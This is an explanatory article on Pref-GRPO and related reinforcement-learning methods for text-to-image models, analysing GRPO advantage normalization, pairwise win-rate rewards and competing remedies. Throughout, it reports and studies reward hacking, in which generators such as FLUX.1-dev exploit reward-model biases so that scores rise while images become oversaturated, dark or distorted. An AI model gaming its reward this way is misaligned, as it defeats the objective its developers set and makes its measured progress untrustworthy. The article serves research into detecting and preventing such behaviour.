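# Pref-GRPO: pairwise preference rewards for training text-to-image models

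## How image generators are trained with rewards, and how the training goes wrong

Pref-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method for training models that generate images from written prompts. Yibin Wang and eight co-authors at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Tencent Hunyuan, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released it on 28 August 2025 and revised their paper on 20 April 2026. They released it with UniGenBench, a benchmark of 600 prompts that tests how faithfully a model follows instructions.

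Reinforcement learning starts after an image generator's ordinary training. The model generates several images for a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and an update makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and long training can exploit its errors, raising the score while the images get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Pref-GRPO is meant to reduce it by replacing each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons the image wins against others from the same prompt.

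### From noise to a group of images

The experiments train FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in 2024. It is a flow-matching model. During its original training, such a model receives mixtures of a real image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Generation runs the other way. It starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps, with the prompt as an extra input, until a clean image remains at $t=0$.

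This procedure is deterministic after the first draw of noise, which makes reinforcement learning difficult for two reasons, according to *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). First, learning from rewards depends on trying variations and finding out which score better. Second, the update needs the probability of each step the model took, which takes a lot of computation when the steps are deterministic.

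To solve this, they add fresh Gaussian noise at every step, which makes each image's path random. They also correct the direction of travel so that, at every value of $t$, the half-finished images have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so a simple formula gives its probability. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) made essentially the same change in *DanceGRPO* in the same month.

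Liu and colleagues control the amount of noise with a parameter $a$. At 0.1, the model explored too little and improved slowly. A value of 0.7 worked well, while far larger values degraded the images so badly that the reward fell to zero. Wang's team kept 0.7.

With this randomness, one prompt can yield a group of $G$ different images. In the main Pref-GRPO experiments, $G$ is 8, and all eight images start from the same initial noise, so they differ only because of the noise added during generation. By contrast, the generic training loop in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws separate starting noise for each output. Xue and colleagues chose shared starting noise after separate noise led to instability and reward hacking in video generation. Sharing the starting noise probably also makes the eight images more alike than they would be if each started from its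 own.

### From scores to an update

The reward model looks only at the finished images and gives image $i$ a reward $R_i$. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An image that scores one standard deviation above its group's average has an advantage of 1, and an image that scores below the average has a negative advantage. Doubling every reward in the group, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the advantages. Older algorithms such as PPO train an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

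The model receives a reward only for the finished image, so every denoising step gets that image's advantage. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of more than 200 follow-up papers, Liu, He and Li (2026) count this equal weighting as a weakness, because early steps determine the layout and late steps the detail.

The update makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. For each step, the objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the step's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated the images, subject to two restraints.

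The first is a clip on the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities. Raising the ratio above $1+\epsilon$ adds nothing to the objective for a step with a positive advantage, and neither does lowering it below $1-\epsilon$ for a step with a negative one. The scores describe images from the older model, so they are a reliable guide only to small changes. The limit can be very tight. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to prevent reward hacking, sets $\epsilon$ at 0.0001.

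Small changes still add up over hundreds of updates, so the second restraint penalizes the total change from the original model. The objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the current model's probability distribution differs from that of a reference copy of the original. For a flow-matching model with Gaussian steps, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the velocities the two models predict, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level.

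Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty, but its score on DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Xue and colleagues saw little difference and left the penalty out. The penalty slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, because it holds the model close to where it started. In a comparison by He and colleagues, a run without the penalty scored 0.94 after 2,000 steps on the GenEval task, while an otherwise identical run with it scored 0.81.

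### Three reward models

The reward models that Wang's team set out to replace are all pointwise, meaning that each image gets its own number.

- **CLIP** is a network that relates images to text. Its score measures how well an image matches the prompt and gives little direct information about whether the image looks good.
- **HPSv2** is a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on human preference data. It predicts how much people will like an image, with a strong component of aesthetic appeal.
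- **UnifiedReward** is a multimodal language model, one that takes images as well as text, fine-tuned to analyse an image and output a score. It covers both visual quality and agreement with the prompt. Four of the nine Pref-GRPO authors, Wang among them, also built UnifiedReward, so one of the rewards they criticise is their own earlier work.

### Reward hacking on FLUX.1-dev

Wang's team trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using different rewards in separate runs. Under UnifiedReward, the score rose quickly while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Under HPSv2, the score also kept rising, but the images failed sooner and more abruptly, becoming severely oversaturated at around step 160. Summing the HPSv2 and CLIP scores reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The team attributes the failures to tiny score differences that Flow-GRPO enlarges when it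 divides by the standard deviation.

The evidence for this damage is mostly sample images from successive stages of training. But Wang's team also evaluated the trained models with three automatic quality measures, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, none of which it had used as a training reward. The HPSv2-trained model scored slightly higher than the original on all three. Its PickScore, for instance, was 22.62, compared with 22.42 for the original. Those scores may come from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse, or the measures may be insensitive to it.

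There is some evidence that image-quality measures may miss problems caused by reward training. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, their image-quality scores did not fall, even though the outputs converged on a single style and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. They suspected that the measures overlapped too much with the reward to reveal the problem.

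The HPSv2 result does have independent support on the same base model. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1, a later release of the same reward model, and described the results as unnatural and "oily". Their measurements show what else changed:

| Reward used to train FLUX | HPS-v2.1 | Pick-a-Pic | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.304 | 0.224 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
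| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.230 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

When Xue and colleagues trained a model on HPS-v2.1 alone, its HPS-v2.1 and Pick-a-Pic preference scores rose, but it became worse at following prompts. Adding CLIP as a second reward made it follow prompts better than it had before training. Wang's team got a worse result from the same two rewards, possibly in part because they combined them differently. Xue and colleagues computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the advantages, because different reward models work on different scales. Wang's team added the raw scores, which lets the reward with the larger spread dominate.

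He and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, with different prompts and at a lower resolution (512 by 512 pixels), and had milder problems. They report that ordinary GRPO significantly improved visual quality but also added unnecessary or undesired details. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. They adopt a formal one, which requires that a model maximising the proxy reward does worse on the true objective than the model did before training. The collapse at step 160 would clearly meet this definition, but it is unclear whether images that are better overall but cluttered do.

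### Evidence from a different kind of model

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and two colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared several rewards on one base model, Janus-Pro, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, much as a language model writes text, so reward hacking in it cannot be caused by flow matching or by the noise that Flow-GRPO adds.

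They trained for about 3,000 steps under each of four reward settings: HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present; ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal model that checks whether the image matches the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with weaker spatial accuracy, and its measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes with the object in the middle, and reduced diversity and realism. The combined reward gave steadier gains, but the images still looked saturated and unreal, consistent with what Wang's team saw when they mixed HPSv2 with CLIP.

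Structural errors appeared under all four settings. They included impossibly bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a flawed image for the same prompt, and checked which one each reward model rated higher. With ties counted as half, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. HPS had an accuracy of 0.53, UnifiedReward 0.65, and ImageReward 0.68. The aesthetic predictor had 0.42, so it rated the flawed image higher more often than the clean one. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, which Wang's team used as independent checks on quality, are therefore weak detectors of this kind of damage. The test covered broken structure but not darkness or oversaturation, so this weakness only partly explains why their scores rose.

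Reward training improved some weaker models but made some stronger ones worse. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images, HPS training raised the realism score of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model from 0.36 to 0.45 but lowered that of the seven-billion-parameter version from 0.55 to 0.47. Xue and colleagues' data show a similar contrast. Training on HPS-v2.1 raised the GenEval score of the old and relatively weak Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.42 to 0.52 but lowered that of the much stronger FLUX. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, but they fit the idea that an imperfect reward can still improve a weak generator and helps a good one less.

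UnifiedReward, which scored 0.65, unusually often gave the clean image and the flawed one exactly the same score, doing so in 92 of the 202 pairs. In the other 110 pairs, it ranked the clean image higher 86 times.

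## The diagnosis: tiny score gaps turned into large training signals

Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO turns these small gaps into large advantages, and that the image generator then over-optimizes for whatever produced them. The paper calls this an illusory advantage. The August 2025 version described it as the fundamental cause of reward hacking, while the April 2026 revision more cautiously calls it "a root cause".

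### The argument and its example

In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four images of a porcelain fox racing a terracotta rabbit on the Great Wall. The table gives their HPSv2 scores and the advantages reported in the paper:

| Image | HPSv2 score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3457 | −0.0037 | −1.44 |
| 2 | 0.3530 | +0.0036 | 1.39 |
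| 3 | 0.3496 | +0.0002 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.3494 | 0.0000 | −0.01 |

The mean is 0.3494 and the standard deviation is 0.0026. The best and worst scores differ by 0.0073, about 2% of a typical score, but the corresponding advantages differ by 2.83. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards image 2 and away from image 1, although their HPSv2 scores are nearly the same.

The revised paper adds a derivation. Write $\Delta R_i$ for an image's reward minus the group mean, $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation, and $\rho_t^i$ for the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. Without the clip and the KL penalty, the gradient of the objective is

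$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\Delta R_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t^i\Big].$$

The sum covers the group's $G$ images and the $T$ denoising steps of each. Wang and colleagues conclude from the factor in front of the sum that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so tightly clustered scores produce large updates. They expect the model to optimize for trivial gains until its images become extreme, and to learn to exploit the reward model's biases, because normalization enlarges those biases too.

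In support of this diagnosis, Pref-GRPO also reports that HPSv2 scores have a smaller standard deviation within groups than UnifiedReward scores, and that training on HPSv2 led to reward hacking sooner.

### Tighter clustering does not enlarge the update

The derivation has a gap. The standard deviation depends on the same differences that appear inside the brackets:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\Delta R_i)^2.$$

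If all the differences in a group become ten times smaller, $\sigma$ does too, so the advantages stay the same. The gradient would grow as $1/\sigma$ only if $\sigma$ fell while the differences stayed fixed, which is impossible. The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$, unless all the scores are equal.

The porcelain fox example shows the same thing. Its advantages would be identical if all the score gaps were a hundred times wider. For any four images whose scores are not all equal, the gap between the highest and lowest advantage is between 2 and $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. The example reaches the top of that range because one image scored high, one scored low and two fell almost exactly in the middle.

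*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another numerical example. One group of images has CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups receive advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. *Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent geometric description, in which normalization projects each group's list of advantages onto a sphere of fixed radius.

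This also weakens the comparison between HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. In the training curves, HPSv2 scores lie around 0.34 and UnifiedReward scores around 3.3, so their raw standard deviations cannot be compared directly. It would be more useful to compare each model's spread of scores with its typical error, which the paper does not measure. The two reward models also have different biases, and HPSv2's may be easier to exploit. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues said only that the smaller spread was "likely" the reason.

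### What normalization does change

Normalization gives every group the same weight, however little its images differ. This makes a narrower version of the diagnosis plausible, in which normalization amplifies scoring errors in groups whose images are close in quality. Suppose a reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.002. In a group whose true quality differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, error accounts for about 1% of the variance in the scores. In a group whose true differences have a standard deviation of 0.002, it accounts for half. GRPO gives both groups equal weight, but if the advantage were just the score minus the group mean, the second group would count about one-seventh as much as the first.

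Exact ties can make the effect stronger. UnifiedReward often gives two images the same score. If seven of eight images tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, however small the difference.

Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a bias pushes in the same direction each time. If HPSv2 favours saturated colours, as Wang and colleagues observed, then saturation may explain most of the gap between the scores of otherwise equally good images. Normalization turns that gap into a full-strength training signal.

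The problem may get worse as training continues. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, found that the standard deviation of rewards within groups falls during training. Updates would otherwise weaken as the images' scores converged, but normalization keeps them at full strength, even though bias probably accounts for more of the remaining differences.

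Zichen Liu and colleagues had already made a similar criticism for language models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out.

### Would a simpler fix work?

Wang and colleagues considered two simple fixes and rejected both. They argue that shrinking the advantages amounts to lowering the learning rate, and that enlarging the standard deviation makes the model less responsive to meaningful differences in reward. In the revised paper they add that shrinking or clipping the advantages makes the updates smaller, but the model is still trained to raise the same unreliable scores.

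This is right for a uniform reduction, because multiplying every advantage by one-half leaves the balance between informative and uninformative groups unchanged. But the reply fits poorly with the paper's claim about the gradient, since a lower learning rate should help if the main problem is that updates are too large.

Their objection does not cover the fix used in Dr. GRPO. Without the division by $\sigma$, groups with small differences lose weight relative to groups with large ones. He and colleagues tested this in their GARDO study by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps to render text accurately. The reward was the accuracy with which optical character recognition (OCR) could read the text. HPSv3, a newer human-preference model, and the aesthetic predictor played no part in the reward:

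| Training method | OCR accuracy | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without division by σ, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

Leaving out the division barely lowered OCR accuracy, so it did not noticeably slow learning. It recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score but only 13% of the lost HPSv3 score. On the GenEval task, it raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original 9.70. He and colleagues concluded that the change helps but is not enough.

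Most of the damage in these runs must therefore have another cause. However, the result may not carry over fully to HPSv2. OCR accuracy and GenEval reward specific, checkable features and depend little on how good the image looks, so a model's images can look worse with little loss of reward, even when every score is accurate. Small, biased differences may matter more with a reward meant to measure appearance. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with and without the division would test the diagnosis more directly.

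### Remedies that build on the diagnosis

Sun and colleagues accept that normalization gives noise too much weight, and suggest three responses: discarding prompts whose images score nearly alike, using more discriminating reward models, or changing the division by $\sigma$. They pursue the last. They first remove the division within each group and show that the best update is then linear in the advantage, so an image with a tenth of the advantage gets a tenth of the push. They consider this still too much for differences that may be noise, and replace the advantage with

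$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta R_i)\,|\Delta R_i|^{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a difference ten times smaller gets one-hundredth of the weight. They divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the updates at a workable size and preserves the relative weights of the groups.

On FLUX.1-dev, their method reached a GenEval score of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO under the same rewards and settings. The original model scored about 0.66 in Xue's measurements, so the main benefit is that training no longer made the model worse at following prompts. The two methods differ in both the normalization and the exponent, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

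Shao and colleagues also adopt the term illusory advantage, and give an example with a standard deviation of 0.0008. Their method estimates a value $Q_i$ for each denoising step from rewards on quick previews of the finished image. It then adds an absolute term to the usual relative one. Leaving aside a weight for each step, their formula simplifies to

$$A_i = \frac{Q_i - \mathrm{mean}(Q)}{\mathrm{std}(Q)} + kQ_i,$$

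where $k$ is a constant chosen for each task. The second term is meant to keep training going when all the images in a group have the same value and the first term vanishes.

In a text-rendering experiment without a KL penalty, this change alone raised ImageReward from 0.58 to 0.86, almost the original model's 0.87, while OCR accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.94. But the first term still enlarges small differences as before, and the second term can only dilute their influence. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for the diagnosis, which Shao and colleagues accept.

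*Neighbor GRPO* proposes a different normalization:

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{\left(\sum_k |A_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad p < 2.$$

This gives less weight to groups whose advantages are all of similar magnitude and more to groups in which a few images stand out. The weight depends on the pattern of the scores, not the size of the gaps, because scaling every difference by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The porcelain fox group, with one high score and one low one, would actually get more weight than a group split evenly into two high and two low scores.

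In a test on FLUX.1-dev, reducing $p$ from 2 to 0.8 lowered the training reward, HPS-v2.1, from 0.379 to 0.372, but raised the UnifiedReward score from 3.132 to 3.166 and the aesthetic score from 6.503 to 6.626. These gains were small, and at $p=0.5$ the UnifiedReward score fell to 3.104.

### A clip that fails to restrain training

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest rival explanation, tracing reward hacking to a failure of the clip on probability ratios.

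In a flow-matching model with Gaussian steps, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s_t^2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average next image under the old and new models, $z$ is the random noise drawn at that step, $s_t$ is the noise level and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The first term is never positive, and the second is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the typical ratio is below 1, further from the upper limit of $1+\epsilon$ that applies to steps with a positive advantage. *GRPO-Guard* reports that no ratios exceeded the upper limit during Flow-GRPO training, while many fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step. The clip therefore limited some decreases in probability but no increases.

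The correction removes the first term and cancels the effect of the noise level on the second, so that ratios centre on 1 and spread similarly at every step. An additional weight evens out the gradients, which had varied about twentyfold between steps. When FLUX.1-dev was trained with DanceGRPO on GenEval, its GenEval score was 0.81 with the correction and 0.80 without it. An average of three quality scores, scaled so that the original model scores 1, was 1.02 with the correction and 0.88 without it.

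Either this mechanism or illusory advantage could be the main cause, and both could contribute. *GRPO-Guard* improved results while still dividing by $\sigma$. *Pref-GRPO* changes the reward and keeps the same ratios and clip, yet it also reports fewer artifacts. Neither proposed cause alone easily explains both improvements. *GRPO-Guard* also acknowledges that its clipping correction cannot eliminate reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

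### Small gaps or suspiciously high scores?

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, deals with those flaws more directly by applying the KL penalty only to images whose rewards look unreliable. To find them, it ranks the images in a batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. It treats an image as uncertain if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on the other two, and it penalizes roughly the most uncertain 10%.

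GARDO also updates the reference model periodically so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to its starting point. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by a measure of how much the image differs from its nearest neighbour in the group.

In the text-rendering experiment, GARDO reached an OCR accuracy of 0.92, with an HPSv3 score of 9.75 and a diversity of 21.60. It matched the accuracy of the GRPO variant that does not divide by $\sigma$, while keeping quality and diversity close to the original model's. HPSv3 is a better check than ImageReward or the aesthetic predictor because GARDO uses those two to choose which images to penalize.

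GARDO is compatible with the idea that small score gaps cause trouble, which He and colleagues endorse separately, but its main purpose is to penalize images with unusually high training rewards and poor scores elsewhere. At least some harmful signals therefore come from large gaps. This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' super-linear shaping, which assumes that images with large advantages are the safer source of improvement. If the generator produces an image that badly fools the reward model, their formula would give that image even more weight.

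He and colleagues also object that comparing every pair of images in Pref-GRPO takes a lot of computation, and that the method works only with preference-based reward models. The second objection is too strong, because win rates can be calculated from any set of numerical scores. The main experiments on these remedies compare them with Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO or related methods, so they don't show whether any of the remedies works better than Pref-GRPO.

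## Replacing scores with win rates

Pref-GRPO keeps the training loop of Flow-GRPO and changes only the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that when two images are close in quality, it is easier to decide which is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. Their other reason for using comparisons is that a comparison leaves out the size of the score difference, which may be mostly noise.

For each prompt, a training step runs as follows:

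1. The image generator produces a group of $G$ images.
2. A pairwise reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, looks at the images two at a time and picks the better one in each pair.
3. Each image receives its win rate as its reward, $w_i = (\text{wins of image } i)/(G-1)$.
4. GRPO normalizes the win rates into advantages, just as it does with scores.
5. The advantages enter the same clipped update as before.

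Suppose four images win 0, 2, 3 and 1 of their three comparisons. Their win rates are 0, 0.67, 1 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. The advantages are therefore −1.34, 0.45, 1.34 and −0.45, and the update pushes the model hardest towards the third image and away from the first.

### A judge that reasons before it chooses

UnifiedReward-Think is a multimodal language model that writes an analysis of two images before choosing the better one. Seven of the nine Pref-GRPO authors built it in 2025, starting from UnifiedReward. They first fine-tuned it on a small set of analyses written by GPT-4o to teach it the format. Next, they used it to analyse a much larger collection of preference data and trained it on the analyses that led to the correct choice. Finally, they trained it on the examples it got wrong, using reinforcement learning with GRPO, so the same algorithm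 trained both the reward model and the image generator.

In a follow-up, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, tested how often various reward models picked the image that people preferred:

| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| UnifiedReward | 71.5% | 60.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3% | 66.0% |

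Random guessing would score about 50%. UnifiedReward-Think beat UnifiedReward by less than one point on the first benchmark and by six on the second. These figures may come from a newer release than the one used in the original Pref-GRPO experiments. Accuracy may also be lower during training, where the judge has to choose between images generated from the same starting noise.

Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. With eight images, each win rate averages seven verdicts, which partly cancels independent mistakes but not a shared bias.

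### What normalization does to win rates

The larger raw variance of win rates cannot explain an improvement, although Wang and colleagues say that it directly suppresses illusory advantage. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1 while pointwise scores cluster tightly, but the next step divides each by its standard deviation, which removes this difference in scale. The highest and lowest advantages in the four-image example are 2.68 apart, compared with 2.83 when advantages are computed from the HPSv2 scores of the porcelain fox.

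Using win rates does change the pattern of the advantages. The paper does not work this out, but it follows from the formula. If the judge's choices form a consistent ranking of eight images, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The advantages are then always ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, no matter how much better the best image is than the rest.

Ranking the porcelain fox images by their HPSv2 scores shows both effects of this:

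| Image | HPSv2 score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3530 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.3496 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3494 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Images 3 and 4 have almost the same score, but ranking them widens the gap between their advantages from 0.08 to 0.89. Pref-GRPO attributes reward hacking to this kind of amplification, and win rates make it worse for near ties.

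A ranking also limits the effect of outliers. With raw scores, one image in a group of eight can have an advantage as high as 2.65, but a consistent ranking never gives it more than 1.53. This helps when the reward model has overrated the image, but if the image really is much better than the others, the image generator learns less from it.

The limit disappears if the judge is inconsistent. If one image wins all seven of its comparisons while the other seven beat one another in cycles and win three each, the winner's advantage is again 2.65. Win rates computed from scores have the same weakness when one image scores higher than seven tied ones.

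As with scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives every group equal weight, however unreliable its verdicts. If every verdict on eight images is random, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. Without the division, the randomly judged group would count a little over half as much as the consistently ranked one. Wang and colleagues report no run that uses win rates without the division, so it is unclear how much the equal weighting matters.

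The paper's claim that win rates are robust to small biases holds only when one image is clearly better. Between equally good images, even a slight bias can decide every comparison. Any benefit of Pref-GRPO must therefore come from ordering the images more reliably, limiting outliers, or both.

### A reward that cannot rise

Every comparison has one winner, so the wins in a group always add up to $G(G-1)/2$ and the average win rate stays at one half throughout training, however much the images improve. Reward hacking therefore cannot show up as a rising average reward. The generator could still learn to exploit the judge, but developers would need another measure to notice. In the follow-up experiments, Wang and colleagues tracked the CLIP score, which rose steadily.

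If the average reward cannot change, it is unclear what training improves. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) answer this question in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* for rewards that depend on the other images in the group. Subtracting the group average normally reduces noise without changing the expected update, because one image's reward does not affect another's. Win rates break this assumption because a win for one image is a loss for another.

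Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, reinforces each output according to its own expected reward plus $\alpha$ times its effect on the total reward of the others, where $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$. They call the process a tournament because $\alpha$ is negative, so an output is reinforced more when it lowers the others' rewards.

For win rates, the result is simple. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ beats a random image from the current model for the same prompt. The expected win rate of $x$ is $p(x)$, and its wins lower the others' total by the same amount. Apart from a constant, the quantity that GRPO reinforces is

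$$p(x) + \frac{1}{G-1}\,p(x) = \frac{G}{G-1}\,p(x).$$

Training thus makes the model more likely to produce images that beat its own current output. The factor, which is 8/7 for a group of eight, only enlarges the step. Gao and colleagues include Pref-GRPO in their review of group-dependent rewards and call this amplification "harmless alone". Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the conclusion if the judge ranks every group consistently, because the standard deviation is then the same for every group.

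As the model improves, each image has to beat better images, so training resembles self-play in a game. Training may not maximize any fixed quantity. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model could in principle keep cycling among the three.

If developers add another reward that depends on the group, GRPO may give it the wrong weight. Pref-GRPO has no term that encourages variety, so a natural addition would be a bonus for images that differ from the rest of the group. With eight images, GRPO gives a symmetric pairwise bonus of this kind only 3/7 of its proper weight. Gao and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on a reward for both quality and diversity. With groups of eight, the number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 3.51. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each output with its contribution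 to the whole group's reward, and it raised the number to 4.55.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues measured the time spent computing rewards while four H800 graphics processors trained FLUX.1-dev and another four ran the reward model:

| Reward | Images per group | Judgments per step | Reward time per step |
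|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward score | 8 | 32 | 3 s |
| UnifiedReward score | 16 | 64 | 5 s |
| Pairwise win rate | 8 | 112 | 7 s |
| Pairwise win rate | 12 | 264 | 14 s |
| Pairwise win rate | 16 | 480 | 22 s |

With 16 images per group, win rates require 7.5 times as many judgments as scores and take 4.4 times as long. The paper gives the time ratio as 3.1, but that compares the 22 seconds for win rates at this group size with the 7 seconds for win rates in groups of eight. Time still grows more slowly than the number of judgments because the server handles many requests in parallel.

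Generating the images takes much longer than judging them. In the follow-up experiments, with nine images per prompt, a full training step on FLUX.1-dev took 109 seconds with UnifiedReward and 124 seconds with UnifiedReward-Think, 14% longer. The objection by He et al. that pairwise comparison is computationally demanding is therefore weak for groups of this size, though it would matter more for large groups or a faster generator.

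The counts also imply that the judge sees each pair once, although the paper's text refers to "each ordered pair", which would mean judging every pair twice, once in each order. The 32 pointwise judgments per step imply four groups of eight images, and each group forms 28 pairs. Judging each pair once takes 112 requests, which matches the reported number, while judging both orders would take 224. The follow-up paper also describes the pairs as unordered.

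Judging each pair only once exposes the result to position bias, the tendency to favour an item because it comes first or second. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, measured this bias in the original UnifiedReward, which can also compare pairs. Swapping the order of two videos reversed its preference in 10% of cases on GenAI-Bench and 30% on their own benchmark of video aesthetics. UnifiedReward-Think may do better or worse.

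If the order of presentation is unrelated to the images' content, position bias adds noise to the win rates without favouring any particular style. But after normalization, that noise can affect training as strongly as real differences between images. If position decided every verdict in a group and the images always appeared in numerical order, the first image could win all seven comparisons and the last none. Randomizing the order would prevent that pattern, and judging each pair in both orders would reveal inconsistent verdicts but require twice as many comparisons.

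Researchers training language models have tried to reduce the number of comparisons, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to do so in *IRPM*. One is a knockout tournament, which needs on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons for $n$ candidates. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, that would be 24 comparisons instead of 28 for eight images, and 64 instead of 120 for sixteen. The other judges every candidate against a single reference chosen from the group, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to $n$, but its signal is probably coarser. If each image could only win or lose against the reference, and the reference were the best in the group, all the others would lose and the results would not distinguish them. Song and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly quantified how much such shortcuts reduce performance.

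Their own solution is to train a pointwise model on pairwise preferences. It critiques and then scores one response at a time, so each candidate needs its own evaluation but no comparisons. They report that it nearly matched the leading pairwise models on tests of judging accuracy and outperformed pairwise models when used to train language models. This is evidence that a pairwise judge doesn't always give a better training signal, although the result may not carry over to images.

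### Later judges and video models

The follow-up by Wang and colleagues, released in February 2026, replaces the judge, UnifiedReward-Think, with UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its criteria instead of applying a fixed checklist to every prompt. For a picture of a child healing a wounded mythical creature, for example, it adds a category for narrative and interaction. They fine-tuned it on 90,000 analyses by GPT-5.2, then trained it to prefer analyses that reached the correct verdict and, when two were both correct, the one with better reasoning.

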